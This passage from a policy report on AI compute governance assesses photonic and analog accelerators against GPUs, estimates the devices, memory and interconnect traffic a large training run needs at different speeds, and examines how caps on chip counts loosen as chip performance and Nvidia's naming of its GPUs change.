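| Lightmatter | 65.5 | 16-bit block format | 78 W, plus 1.6 W of light | images, text, Atari games | 0.07 | 34 |
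| IBM HERMES | 63.1 | 8-bit inputs, weights of about 4 bits | 6.5 W | running neural networks | 0.03 | 71 |
| Lightelligence PACE | 8.2 | 7.61 effective bits | 3.4 W | Ising problems | 0.004 | 550 |
| LightIN | 1.92 | over 6.22 bits | 1.8 W | image recognition | 0.001 | 2,300 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 0.054 | typical error of 19% in a single pass | 2.5 W, projected | digits and small photographs | 0.00003 | 83,000 |

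### Optical devices that score above a GPU

One optical device, a vision chip called ACCEL that sorted images into three classes, has a measured speed above the H100's. Hadia and colleagues list it at 4,550 TOPS, which at face value is 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed.

More than 99% of those operations take place in optics that scatter incoming light in a fixed pattern. The count is the number of multiplications and additions a digital computer would need to produce an equivalent result. An ordinary camera lens would also score highly by this method, because the way it bends light amounts to a large matrix multiplication. Other optical designs have higher totals because they work with complex numbers, and multiplying two of those counts as four ordinary multiplications and two additions. Hadia and colleagues warn that ratios between such figures and GPU speeds don't demonstrate an advantage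 in real applications.

Meyer and colleagues note that optical systems with fixed weights can be very fast and efficient but typically perform only one kind of transformation. Training changes the weights at every step, so a fixed pattern could at most prepare the inputs for a model that other hardware trains. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing about training capacity from ACCEL's figure of 2.3.

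### Projections of very large gains

The boldest projection backed by a published design comes from Microsoft. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a machine in which small LEDs represent the inputs and the pixels of a light modulator hold the weights. Detectors add up the light, analog electronics process the sums, and the result goes back to the LEDs. This loop repeats about every 20 nanoseconds until the values settle, and the machine converts them to digital form only at the end.

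Microsoft's machine has 16 LEDs and 256 weights with 9-bit precision. It can handle 4,096 weights by processing them in 16 parts, one after another. The team trained the models on a digital simulation of the hardware, then used the machine to classify images of digits and clothing. At 20 nanoseconds per loop, the machine performs matrix multiplication at about 0.026 TOPS.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* projects that a machine with 100 million weights would run at 400,000 TOPS at 8 bits and draw 800 watts. That speed would match about 200 H100s or 89 B200s. It would also be about 16 million times the speed of the existing optical hardware, because the machine would have 390,000 times as many weights and a loop 40 times as fast. Microsoft argues that companies already make LEDs, modulators and detectors at large scale, but shrinking these parts and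 aligning them in three dimensions is a substantial engineering task.

Even if the projection is right, k depends on what counts as a device. The machine would consist of 25 optical modules, each about 4 centimetres across. Its k would be 200 if a rule counted the whole machine as one device, but 8 if it counted each module. The figure of 25 assumes that one module can handle both positive and negative weights. If they need separate modules, the number of modules doubles and the k per module falls to 4.

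Other projections are more modest. The Lightmatter team told Physics World that its design could scale to 512 × 512 units on a single die. At the current clock rate, that would give 262 TOPS, about a quarter of an H100's 16-bit throughput. The existing 128 × 128 core covers about 350 square millimetres, so the units would have to be far smaller for sixteen times as many to fit on one die. FieldCore, the chip in *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (2026), sends many data streams through the same circuit on different wavelengths and radio frequencies. Its projected throughput is 69 TOPS, and the demonstration used handwritten digits.

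Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues simulated larger arrays with realistic converters and lasers. Their best case, an interferometer mesh, reaches up to 10 TOPS per square millimetre. At that density, a photonic chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the H100's die, would perform 8,000 TOPS, four times the H100's 8-bit rate. But the simulated precision corresponds to about 4-bit weights, and Nvidia's B300 already performs 13,500 TOPS at that precision. The area also excludes the memory a complete accelerator would need.

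Companies often state gains per watt, which are easy to mistake for gains per device. Microsoft projects 500 TOPS per watt, over 100 times its figure for the latest GPUs. The gain per device would be similar only because the planned machine would draw as much power as a GPU. IBM's chip is more efficient than an H100, but it would take 31 of them to match an H100's speed. The start-ups Neurophos, Q.ANT and Lumai also advertise large gains from optical processors. Such claims can support a value of k only once someone has measured a complete device's operations per second at a stated precision.

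### What slows a fast core down

#### Conversion

Optical and analog cores still have to exchange data with digital memory. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls the overhead of converters and memory a "system tax". The paper also finds that published photonic results differ by orders of magnitude even between similar designs, partly because the field has no common method for including this overhead.

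In the processor by Meyer and colleagues, converters and amplifiers use most of the energy. The whole system would do 0.022 TOPS per watt, less than a hundredth of the H100's figure at 8 bits. Running the array faster requires larger converters that use more energy per conversion. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that an analog-to-digital converter at 10 GHz needs about three times the area and over three times the energy per conversion step of one at 1 GHz. A tenfold increase in clock rate would therefore increase the converters' power more than thirtyfold.

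#### Noise

Analog circuits carry errors from one step to the next, whereas digital circuits restore every value to a clean 0 or 1. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reports that noise in lasers and detectors, along with drift with temperature, usually limits analog optical computing to 4 to 8 effective bits. Each additional bit halves the gap between neighbouring values, so the signal must be twice as strong relative to the noise. Lightmatter says that the energy needed for photonic computation rises at least exponentially with precision.

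Designers can also trade speed for precision. Meyer and colleagues measured an error of 19.4% when their processor did each multiplication once, and 10.9% when it averaged four attempts. The averaging added almost one bit of precision but cut throughput by three quarters. Further averaging couldn't bring the error much below 3%, because some of it came from inaccurate weights rather than random noise.

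High clock rates can also reduce accuracy. The chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) reaches 0.96 TOPS at its highest data rate, where it classified flowers in a small standard dataset with 83.3% accuracy. At half that rate, its accuracy was 93.3%. A rating that combined 0.96 TOPS with 93.3% accuracy would therefore overstate the chip's demonstrated performance.

#### Memory

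An array is fast only while it holds the weights it needs. IBM's chip holds 4.2 million weights, a tiny part of a current model, and a model with a trillion weights would fill about 240,000 such chips. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents a denser analog block, built from flash memory, that stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than IBM's entire chip holds. But flash is slow to rewrite, so it suits a finished model better than one in training.

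A chip that can't hold the whole model has to load it piece by piece. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) notes that the weights of large language models don't fit on analog arrays, so the system has to keep bringing them in from outside, which gives up part of the benefit of calculating inside the memory. Loading can also be very slow. The processor by Meyer and colleagues takes 62 milliseconds to load 27 weights. At a billion steps per second, it would have to process 62 million input vectors between reloads to spend even half its time calculating. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the delay to control electronics that a better design could speed up.

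Faster arithmetic also wouldn't speed up data movement, which Lightmatter says now takes at least as much time and energy as the calculations in AI workloads. If a run spent half its time on each and couldn't do both at once, an infinitely fast core would only double the run's speed.

#### Training

Running a model takes one pass through its weights. Training needs a second pass in the opposite direction to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then a correction to every weight. These corrections are usually tiny. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so a correction much smaller than the gap between adjacent values is lost to rounding. Digital training avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. An analog accelerator could do the same, but it would have to reload its arrays from the copy after each correction. Liu and colleagues say that limited switching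 speed and endurance hold back photonic devices made from phase-change materials, and frequent reloading would make both problems worse.

A few small systems have trained in hardware. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a device that learned to classify and group images of 112 × 112 pixels while performing 0.12 TOPS. Matching one H100 at 8 bits would take more than 16,000 devices of that speed. The device updated its weights 60 billion times per second, so slow reloading isn't inherent to photonics. Hadia and colleagues list several photonic chips that ran training on the chip itself, including one that did the entire backward pass. For electronic arrays, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) cites a first demonstration from 2025 of second-order training, which adjusts the weights using both the slope of the error and how quickly that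 slope changes.

### Which values of k are realistic

Among photonic and analog devices that can change their weights and run standard networks, the highest demonstrated k is 0.07. The B200, an ordinary digital chip, has a k of about 2.3 at both 8 and 16 bits and can train large models with existing software.

Values of k from about 4 to 200 are claims or calculations about future hardware. The lower end requires optical modules or large photonic chips to perform as simulated, and the upper end also requires a rule that counts a machine with 25 modules as one device. Values of 10, 100 or 1,000 for a complete accelerator that can train a large model are hypothetical, though useful for testing how a cap would behave. Lightmatter's processor would have to become about 150 times as fast to reach a k of 10 at 16 bits, and it would also need enough memory and precision for training.

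Photonics may change AI clusters sooner in the links between chips than in the chips themselves. Lightmatter says it is now fully committed to connecting chips with light because interconnect is the problem its customers need to solve today. Faster links would raise a cluster's interconnect capacity without changing k.

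## How many devices and links would the same training run need?

If each device performs k times as many operations per second, a training run needs about 1/k as many devices, until memory or links become the limit. The amount of data the devices must exchange falls far less. In the example here, making each device 100 times faster would cut the number of devices by 99% but total traffic by only about 30%, or 60% if each device's memory also grew a hundredfold.

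### From operations to devices

Dividing the operations in the whole run by the operations one device completes gives the number of devices:

N = C / (P × u × T)

C is the total number of operations, P the peak rate of one device, u the utilisation and T the duration. The example is a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each device peaks at 10^15 operations per second, about the 16-bit speed of an H100, and averages 40% of that over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. In that time one device completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 145,000 devices. With the same utilisation and duration, the run needs 14,500 devices at k = 10, 1,450 at k = 100 and 145 at k = 1,000.

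*Training compute thresholds*, a report by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run, one from the hardware and one from the model's size. The example uses both, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes cases that can be used to check each method. The guidelines estimate that a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At full speed the chips would have done 1.3 × 10^24, so the implied utilisation is 49%, above the 40% assumed here.

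The estimate from model size is 6 times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each weight takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. For a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, the figure in the guidelines. By the same rule, a model with a trillion weights would process about 83 trillion tokens in the example run.

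### The memory floor

The devices must also hold the model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes of training state per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how a change in the weight would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into corrections

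A trillion weights therefore need 16 terabytes, which fills 200 devices with 80 gigabytes each. The run needs enough devices for both its operations and its memory, so the larger of the two numbers applies. At k = 1, the cluster has 11,600 terabytes, so memory doesn't affect its size. At k = 1,000, the 145 devices needed for the operations would have only 11.6 terabytes between them, so the run needs 200. Memory determines the number of devices once k exceeds about 725.

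In 2019, by contrast, computing speed was a tighter constraint than memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 GPUs could hold the state of a trillion-weight model, with 16 gigabytes on each, but that training it on them could take more than a year.

Two hundred devices is a minimum, because training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a model with 100 billion weights and a batch of 32 texts needs about 60 gigabytes for activations, even when the system saves only some and recalculates the rest. They also found that, in extreme cases, training ran out of memory with over 30% still free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

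A developer can also use fewer devices than the minimum by moving part of the training state to the host computers' memory, but the transfers slow training. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which such transfers took up to half of training time, and a faster device would lose more operations during each wait.

Many recent models are sparse, so each token uses only part of the weights. If the example model had five trillion weights and used a fifth of them per token, training it would take the same number of operations but require at least 1,000 devices. Memory would then determine the number of devices once k reached 145.

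### Traffic between replicas

Each replica in the example occupies 200 devices, so the original cluster holds about 725 replicas. After each batch of text, every replica has its own gradient, and each one needs the sum of all the gradients.

The usual method is a ring. The system divides the gradient into as many pieces as there are replicas, R. In the first round, partial sums pass from neighbour to neighbour until each replica holds the finished sum of one piece. In the second round the finished pieces travel around the ring until every replica has all of them. Each replica receives (R − 1)/R of a full gradient in each round. If S is the size of the gradient, the total for all replicas is:

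traffic between replicas per step = 2(R − 1)S

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the same total and shows that it is the minimum when each message carries a partial sum. Switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve the data the GPUs receive.

At 2 bytes per weight, S is 2 terabytes, so the 725 replicas exchange about 2,900 terabytes per step. This falls to 284 terabytes with 72 replicas at k = 10, and to 24 terabytes with seven replicas at k = 100. At k = 1,000 there is only one replica, so there is nothing to exchange.

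The capacity this requires depends on how often steps occur. With a batch of 40 million tokens, the run has about 2.1 million steps of 4.1 seconds each. Traffic between replicas averages 700 terabytes per second at k = 1, 68 at k = 10 and 5.8 at k = 100. The rate per device stays between 4 and 5 gigabytes per second, because each device still handles one two-hundredth of the gradient and steps are no more frequent. A cluster of faster devices can therefore use the same kind of external link as the H100, but needs far fewer in total.

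The traffic depends heavily on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume batches of 4 million tokens, which would mean ten times as many steps and ten times the traffic, so each H100 would receive 48 gigabytes per second. According to *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), InfiniBand, the network that joins H100 servers, carries 100 gigabytes per second per GPU counting both directions, or 50 each way. Larger batches reduce the traffic, but beyond a critical size the extra text improves each correction very little. How fast this critical size grows as training runs get larger is disputed, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call it a crucial question that has received little attention.

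### Traffic inside a replica

Devices that share a replica of the model exchange activations as well as gradients, many times per step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates the difference between internal and external links with a group of 128 chips that can communicate quickly with each other but have too little external bandwidth to send gradients out.

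The example model has 100 layers and a width of 28,900, meaning that a list of 28,900 numbers represents each token between layers. A replica splits each layer into 8 slices, one per device, and groups the layers into 25 stages of four, so 8 × 25 = 200 devices hold the whole model.

Each slice produces only part of the sum for a layer's output, so the 8 devices must add their results together, as the replicas do with gradients. They do this once per layer in the forward pass and once per layer in the backward pass. For L layers, t slices, a width of d and a batch of b tokens, the devices send a total of 4Lbd(t − 1) numbers per step.

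The devices in each stage pass their output to the next stage, and the backward pass returns gradients along the same route. With s stages, they send 2bd(s − 1) numbers in total.

At 2 bytes per number, the slices exchange about 6,500 terabytes per step and the stages about 110. Their combined traffic averages 1,600 terabytes per second, more than twice the traffic between replicas at k = 1.

Neither formula includes the number of replicas. The batch b covers the whole cluster, so with fewer replicas each one processes more of it. If memory per device stays at 80 gigabytes, a replica still needs 200 devices, so the layout and the total traffic stay the same. With a tenth as many devices, each must then carry ten times as much traffic.

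| k | Devices | Average traffic inside replicas, per device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145,000 | 11 GB/s |
| 10 | 14,500 | 110 GB/s |
| 100 | 1,450 | 1,100 GB/s |
| 1,000 | 200 | 8,000 GB/s |

An H100 can receive 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink. At k = 10, the traffic would use about a quarter of that bandwidth. At k = 100, it would need more than twice that bandwidth, so the run would last at least 245 days instead of 100. To finish in 100 days over H100 links, a developer would need at least 3,500 devices, however fast each one was. In this layout, link bandwidth starts to limit how few devices a developer can use at a k of about 40, long before memory does.

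#### Other ways to divide the model

A different layout, with two slices and 100 stages of one layer each, would cut this traffic almost fivefold. But a long pipeline leaves devices idle unless the batch is split into many small portions, called microbatches, that pass through the stages one after another. The most efficient schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe needs almost two microbatches per stage, or about 200 here instead of 50. Each device must read its weights from memory again for every microbatch, so smaller microbatches put more load on memory.

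The developer could also divide only the storage, without using slices or stages. Each device then keeps a share of the training state, collects a layer's full weights just before using them, and discards them afterwards (Mehta, 2026, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*). For a model with 70 billion weights on eight devices, this reduces each device's training state from 1,120 to 140 gigabytes but raises its traffic from 245 to 368 gigabytes per step.

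With 200 devices at k = 1,000, total traffic would be only about 290 terabytes per second. But each device would process 200,000 tokens per step and would need to store about 1.2 terabytes of activations, even if it saved only the input to each layer. A device with 80 gigabytes of memory would have to process its tokens in small portions and collect the weights again for each portion, so the saving in traffic would disappear.

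### If memory grows with speed

If memory also grows by a factor of k, a replica needs 20 devices at k = 10 and two at k = 100, and the number of replicas stays at 725. Traffic between replicas therefore stays at 700 terabytes per second, but each device carries k times as much of it, which is 48 gigabytes per second at k = 10 and 480 at k = 100.

Traffic inside replicas falls because fewer devices share a model. At k = 10, with 4 slices and 5 stages, it drops from 1,600 to about 670 terabytes per second. At k = 100, with 2 slices, it is about 220. At k = 1,000, every device holds a complete model, so there is no traffic inside replicas, and 145 replicas exchange gradients at about 140 terabytes per second.

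More memory therefore moves the load from the links inside replicas to the links between them. At k = 100, total traffic is about 920 terabytes per second with a hundred times the memory and about 1,600 without the extra memory, compared with 2,300 for the original cluster.

Wafer-scale chips come closest to this case among existing hardware. Hu and colleagues describe Tesla's Dojo training tile, which joins 25 dies into one unit, with 2 terabytes per second across each die edge. If a rule counts the tile as one device, traffic between its dies does not count as traffic between devices. Putting more chips in a device to make it faster can also add memory and connections, but a faster optical core does not automatically add either.

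### Comparison with published limits

The traffic estimates follow from particular layouts, so a better layout might in principle need far less. Research on matrix multiplication limits how much less. Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds*, compare two minimums for the data each device must exchange. For two n × n matrices on N devices, the leading terms are:

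- 2n³ / (N√M), if each device has only M numbers' worth of memory to work with
- 3n² / N^(2/3), even if memory is unlimited

Multiplying the traffic per device by N, the number of devices, gives the total. When memory is scarce, the total is 2n³/√M, which does not depend on N. In the example, traffic inside replicas follows this pattern because training state fills the 80 gigabytes of memory. With unlimited memory, the total is proportional to the cube root of N. A hundredfold reduction in devices therefore cuts total traffic by at most a factor of 4.6, so each device carries at least 22 times as much. *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (2012) derives the same two patterns, without the exact constants.

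Training multiplies long, thin matrices, because a batch has many more tokens than a layer has inputs. For such matrices, total traffic can fall faster as the number of chips falls. Al Daas and colleagues give the example of multiplying a 9,600 × 2,400 matrix by a 2,400 × 600 one. By their formulas, 512 processors must each exchange at least 211,000 numbers, or 108 million in total. Three processors must each exchange at least 960,000, but the total is only 2.9 million, because only the smallest of the three matrices has to move. Total traffic between the replicas in a training run also falls almost in proportion to their number, because each replica keeps its own portion of the text and exchanges only gradients.

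Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a whole training run instead of one multiplication. They find that, for a fixed model and batch, adjusting replicas, stages and slices together as the cluster changes size minimizes traffic. With the proportions they give, their traffic formula implies that total traffic varies with the fourth root of the number of devices. At k = 100, traffic would fall by a factor of 3.2, close to the 2.5 in the example with larger memories.

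Their model also supports 40% utilisation for the original cluster. In three-month runs on H100s, data movement starts to reduce utilisation substantially at about 2 × 10^28 operations, 40 times the size of the example run. But they assume H100 links throughout. To stay busy while exchanging results, a device needs a slice of a layer whose minimum width is proportional to the device's speed divided by its link rate. For an eight-GPU H100 server connected by InfiniBand, that width is about 26,400. A server ten times as fast with the same links would need slices 264,000 wide, about nine times the width of the example model.

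Hu and colleagues also found that links constrain training at k = 1. In their model of GPT-3 training on 16,384 H100s, raising NVLink bandwidth from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second cut the training time by 36.9%.

#### Simplifications

The traffic figures are averages over a training step. Real traffic comes in bursts, and devices often have to wait for it, so the links need spare capacity. The estimates also assume that the network can deliver data wherever it is needed. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of machine-learning infrastructure, treats capacity across the network as a separate constraint, because a network can have enough capacity at each device but too little between its two halves. The training text adds almost no traffic, typically less than 1 megabyte per second according to the same model.

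The estimates for fast devices are optimistic because they ignore hardware failures and part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. They also assume that reading from memory keeps up with the arithmetic. An H100 has to process about 590 tokens each time it reads its weights to keep its arithmetic units busy. With the same memory speed, a device at k = 100 would need about 59,000. The first stage of the pipeline holds about 25 microbatches at once, so each of its devices would need about 43 gigabytes for activations, more than half its memory.

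Delays between devices matter less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate a delay of at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the exchange that follows. Over the example's 2.1 million steps, these delays add up to about two hours, whatever the value of k.

### Results for each k

The table holds the duration at 100 days and the batch at 40 million tokens. It counts links between devices and switches, but not links between switches. Links run at H100 speeds, which are 450 gigabytes per second each way inside a replica and 50 between replicas. All of a GPU's NVLink ports count as one link. Every device has at least one link of each kind it needs, and more where the average traffic would exceed the capacity of one. Hu and colleagues report that a network with three layers of switches can connect at most 100,000 GPUs, so the original cluster would need a larger design, while the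 smaller ones could use fewer layers.

| k | Memory per device | Devices | Links | Aggregate peak throughput (operations per second) | Capacity between replicas | Capacity inside replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 GB | 145,000 | 290,000 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 700 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
| 10 | 80 GB | 14,500 | 29,000 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 68 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
| 100 | 80 GB | 1,450 | 5,800 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 5.8 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
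| 1,000 | 80 GB | 200 | 3,600 | 2 × 10^20 | none | 1,600 TB/s |
| 10 | 800 GB | 14,500 | 29,000 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 700 TB/s | 670 TB/s |
| 100 | 8 TB | 1,450 | 16,000 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 700 TB/s | 220 TB/s |
| 1,000 | 80 TB | 145 | 2,900 | 1.45 × 10^20 | 140 TB/s | none |

Aggregate throughput is the same in every row except k = 1,000 with 80 gigabytes per device, where the memory floor forces the developer to buy 38% more throughput than the run needs.

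Lower utilisation would raise most of these numbers. At 20% instead of 40%, the run would need twice as many devices and twice the aggregate throughput wherever operations, rather than memory, determine the device count. Twice as many replicas would exchange about twice as much data. Total traffic inside replicas would not change, because the cluster would still process the same text in the same time, so each device would carry half as much traffic. At k = 1,000, the run would need 290 devices for its operations, and memory would no longer determine the device count.

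Utilisation is also likely to fall as k rises. If a developer kept 80 gigabytes of memory and one H100-speed link per device inside each replica, the 3,500 devices needed to carry the traffic would run at about 16% utilisation at k = 100 and under 2% at k = 1,000. At k = 1,000, the cluster would train the model no faster than the original cluster, despite having a peak of 3.5 × 10^21 operations per second, 24 times the original's.

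## What happens to a cap stated in chips?

A cap of 1,000 chips allows more than 12 times as much computing power, measured by TPP, with Nvidia's 2026 chips as with its 2022 chips. A photonic device with a k of 100 would loosen the cap much further in a single purchase. Counting chips still appeals to regulators because it is simple, but it is simple only if everyone agrees on what one chip is.

### The case for counting

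Accelerators have serial numbers, and manufacturers record who buys them, so an inspector can check the devices in a building against sales records without any performance data. If the count doesn't match the records, someone can recount the devices.

The industry already reports its hardware by number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's GTC conference in March 2025 that the top four cloud providers had bought 1.3 million Hopper chips in 2024, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's xAI as 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

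A chip's throughput is easier to dispute than a chip count. By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200, so a 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100. But McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. A chip count treats the 910C as one chip in either case. Counting chips would also avoid the argument over how many operations an optical device such as the vision chip ACCEL performs.

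However, counting errors matter more as devices get faster. Missing ten H100s in a cluster of 145,000 makes almost no difference, but at k = 100, ten missed devices have the throughput of 1,000 H100s.

### How fast the limit loosens

The table shows what 1,000 of each Nvidia chip amount to. The Rubin score is based on the 50 petaflops at 4 bits reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* (2026). The Rubin Ultra score is based on the 100 petaflops reported by The Decoder.

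| Chip | Year | TPP | 1,000 chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 1,000 |
| B200 | 2025 | 36,000 | 2,280 |
| B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 3,410 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 200,000 | 12,600 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027, planned | 400,000 | 25,300 |

TPP per chip grew by about 89% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, the computing power allowed under a fixed chip count doubles every 13 months and grows tenfold in under four years. Much of the growth comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which IFP thought most training did not yet use in December 2025. The 8-bit speed rose by only about 31% a year from the H100 to the B200. At that rate, the computing power allowed doubles every two and a half years and takes more than eight years to grow tenfold.

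The figures for Rubin are Nvidia's own. CRN Asia also reports 35 petaflops for training at 4 bits, 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell. Nvidia says Rubin can train with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* ties this claim to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If the claim is right, a buyer who replaced 1,000 Blackwells with 1,000 Rubins could do four times as much training without exceeding the cap.

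A sudden jump in k would have the same effect as several years of ordinary progress. The next table assumes 1,000 devices at 40% utilisation, each capable of 10^15 operations per second at k = 1, with links and memory that keep pace with the chips.

| k | Time to reach 10^25 operations (the EU threshold) | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 days | 40 years |
| 10 | 29 days | 4 years |
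| 100 | 3 days | 145 days |

If the devices at k = 100 had only the links and memory of an H100, the larger run would take about a year in the layout used earlier. Even then, the cap would delay the run but no longer prevent it.

A regulator could lower the cap as chips improve. If chip performance grows 31% a year, a cap of 1,000 would have to fall to about 760 after one year and 250 after five to hold computing power constant. But the lower cap would also apply to old hardware. Someone who bought 1,000 H100s at the start would have to remove 750 of them, although the cluster had become no more powerful. Exempting old chips, or setting a separate limit for each chip model, would avoid this but require the regulator to compare the performance of different chips.

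### Weaker chips reach the limit first

Huawei builds large systems to make up for slower chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, and McGuire reports that the company markets it as a competitor to Nvidia's racks of 72 chips.

If a 910C has about 12,000 TPP, as IFP's comparison with the H200 implies, Huawei's whole CloudMatrix system has 4.6 million. A rack of 72 B200s has 2.6 million, and a rack of 72 B300s has 3.9 million. The CloudMatrix therefore has 1.2 to 1.8 times the peak computing power of an Nvidia rack, but more than five times as many chips. A cap of 380 chips would allow five racks of B300s, with a total of 19 million TPP, but not a single CloudMatrix.

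The difference is even larger at the national level. In McGuire's most generous scenario for Huawei, Huawei makes 4 million AI chips in 2027 and Nvidia makes about 10 million. Huawei's output would be 40% of Nvidia's by number but only 2% by computing power. McGuire notes that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C, so buyers would get less computing power under the same chip cap.

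A treaty that gave both countries the same number of chips would therefore give the United States far more computing power, and China would have little reason to sign it. The imbalance may be welcome in export controls, which aim to keep the United States ahead. In both cases, a limit on the number of chips encourages buyers to choose the most powerful ones they can get.

Today's photonic processors would fare worse under a cap stated in chips than Huawei's chips would. A thousand of Lightmatter's processors would match about 66 H100s, and a thousand of Lightelligence's PACE devices would match about four. A laboratory using them could reach the cap and still have almost no capacity to train a large model.

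### What counts as one chip

Nvidia has twice changed what it counts as one GPU. It first counted each two-die Blackwell package as one, so it called a rack with 72 packages NVL72. In his keynote on 18 March 2025, Huang said this "was wrong", according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From then on, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU, so the next rack, with 72 two-die Rubin packages, would be called the Vera Rubin NVL144.

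By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages. CRN Asia reports that the company renamed the rack Vera Rubin NVL72, and that Dion Harris, an Nvidia executive, said the change was for consistency with Blackwell. The change made a company blog post about an October 2025 industry summit confusing, because Nvidia added a note about the new name but left in a mention of a rack of "576 Rubin Ultra GPUs", which counts dies.

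The old labels then came back into use with new meanings. The table compares how two articles from the research firm SemiAnalysis describe them: *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) and *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026).

| Label | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | one rack with 72 Rubin packages (144 dies) | one rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) |
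| NVL576 | one rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages (576 dies) | eight racks with 576 Rubin Ultra packages (2,304 dies) |

The NVL144 of 2026 is thus close to what Nvidia called the NVL576 a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, the 2026 version has at least four times the performance of the original NVL144, a rack of 72 Rubins. A limit written as "seven NVL144 racks" in 2025 would have come to allow at least four times the performance within a year.

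Sales records can also differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count packages or dies. Futuriom reports that the top four cloud providers had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025, containing 3.6 million dies. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) puts their purchases for the year at nearly 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs. An auditor who compared the Forrester figure with a count of packages might conclude half the chips were missing.

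#### Counting dies instead

A regulator could define a device as a single die, regardless of what the manufacturer calls a GPU. This would have prevented most of the cap's loosening between the H100 and the B200. A B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, but that power is split between two dies, each only about 14% faster than the H100's single die. But each Rubin die has a TPP of about 100,000, over six times that of an H100, so a cap on dies would still have needed revision by 2026.

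A die count also penalizes chips made from many small dies. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies in each package, so an eight-package server would count as 64 GPUs, as Patel and colleagues jokingly point out. The MI325X, which is built the same way, has a TPP of 20,919, or about 2,600 per die. A cap of 1,000 dies would allow 1,000 H100s but only 125 MI325Xs, which together have a sixth of the H100s' computing power.

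The rule would need to define which dies count, because Rubin has two more dies that handle communication rather than calculation. Dies can also far outnumber finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. Dies sit inside sealed packages, so an inspector could no longer rely on walking past the racks and would need the manufacturer's documents or an X-ray.

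Optical hardware makes the choice harder. Lightmatter's single package holds six chips, and Microsoft's planned optical computer would have a k of 200 per machine but 8 per module. A wafer-scale processor is a single piece of silicon that isn't cut into dies. An inspector couldn't identify optical processors just by looking for optical parts, because ordinary clusters are full of them. Huang said each GPU in a 250,000-GPU cluster would need six optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back but do no calculations for the model.

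### Performance density

A limit on the power of each chip has the opposite weakness to a limit on their number, because a buyer can combine many chips that each stay below it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the export-control entry for AI chips, and one addition was meant to close this gap:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

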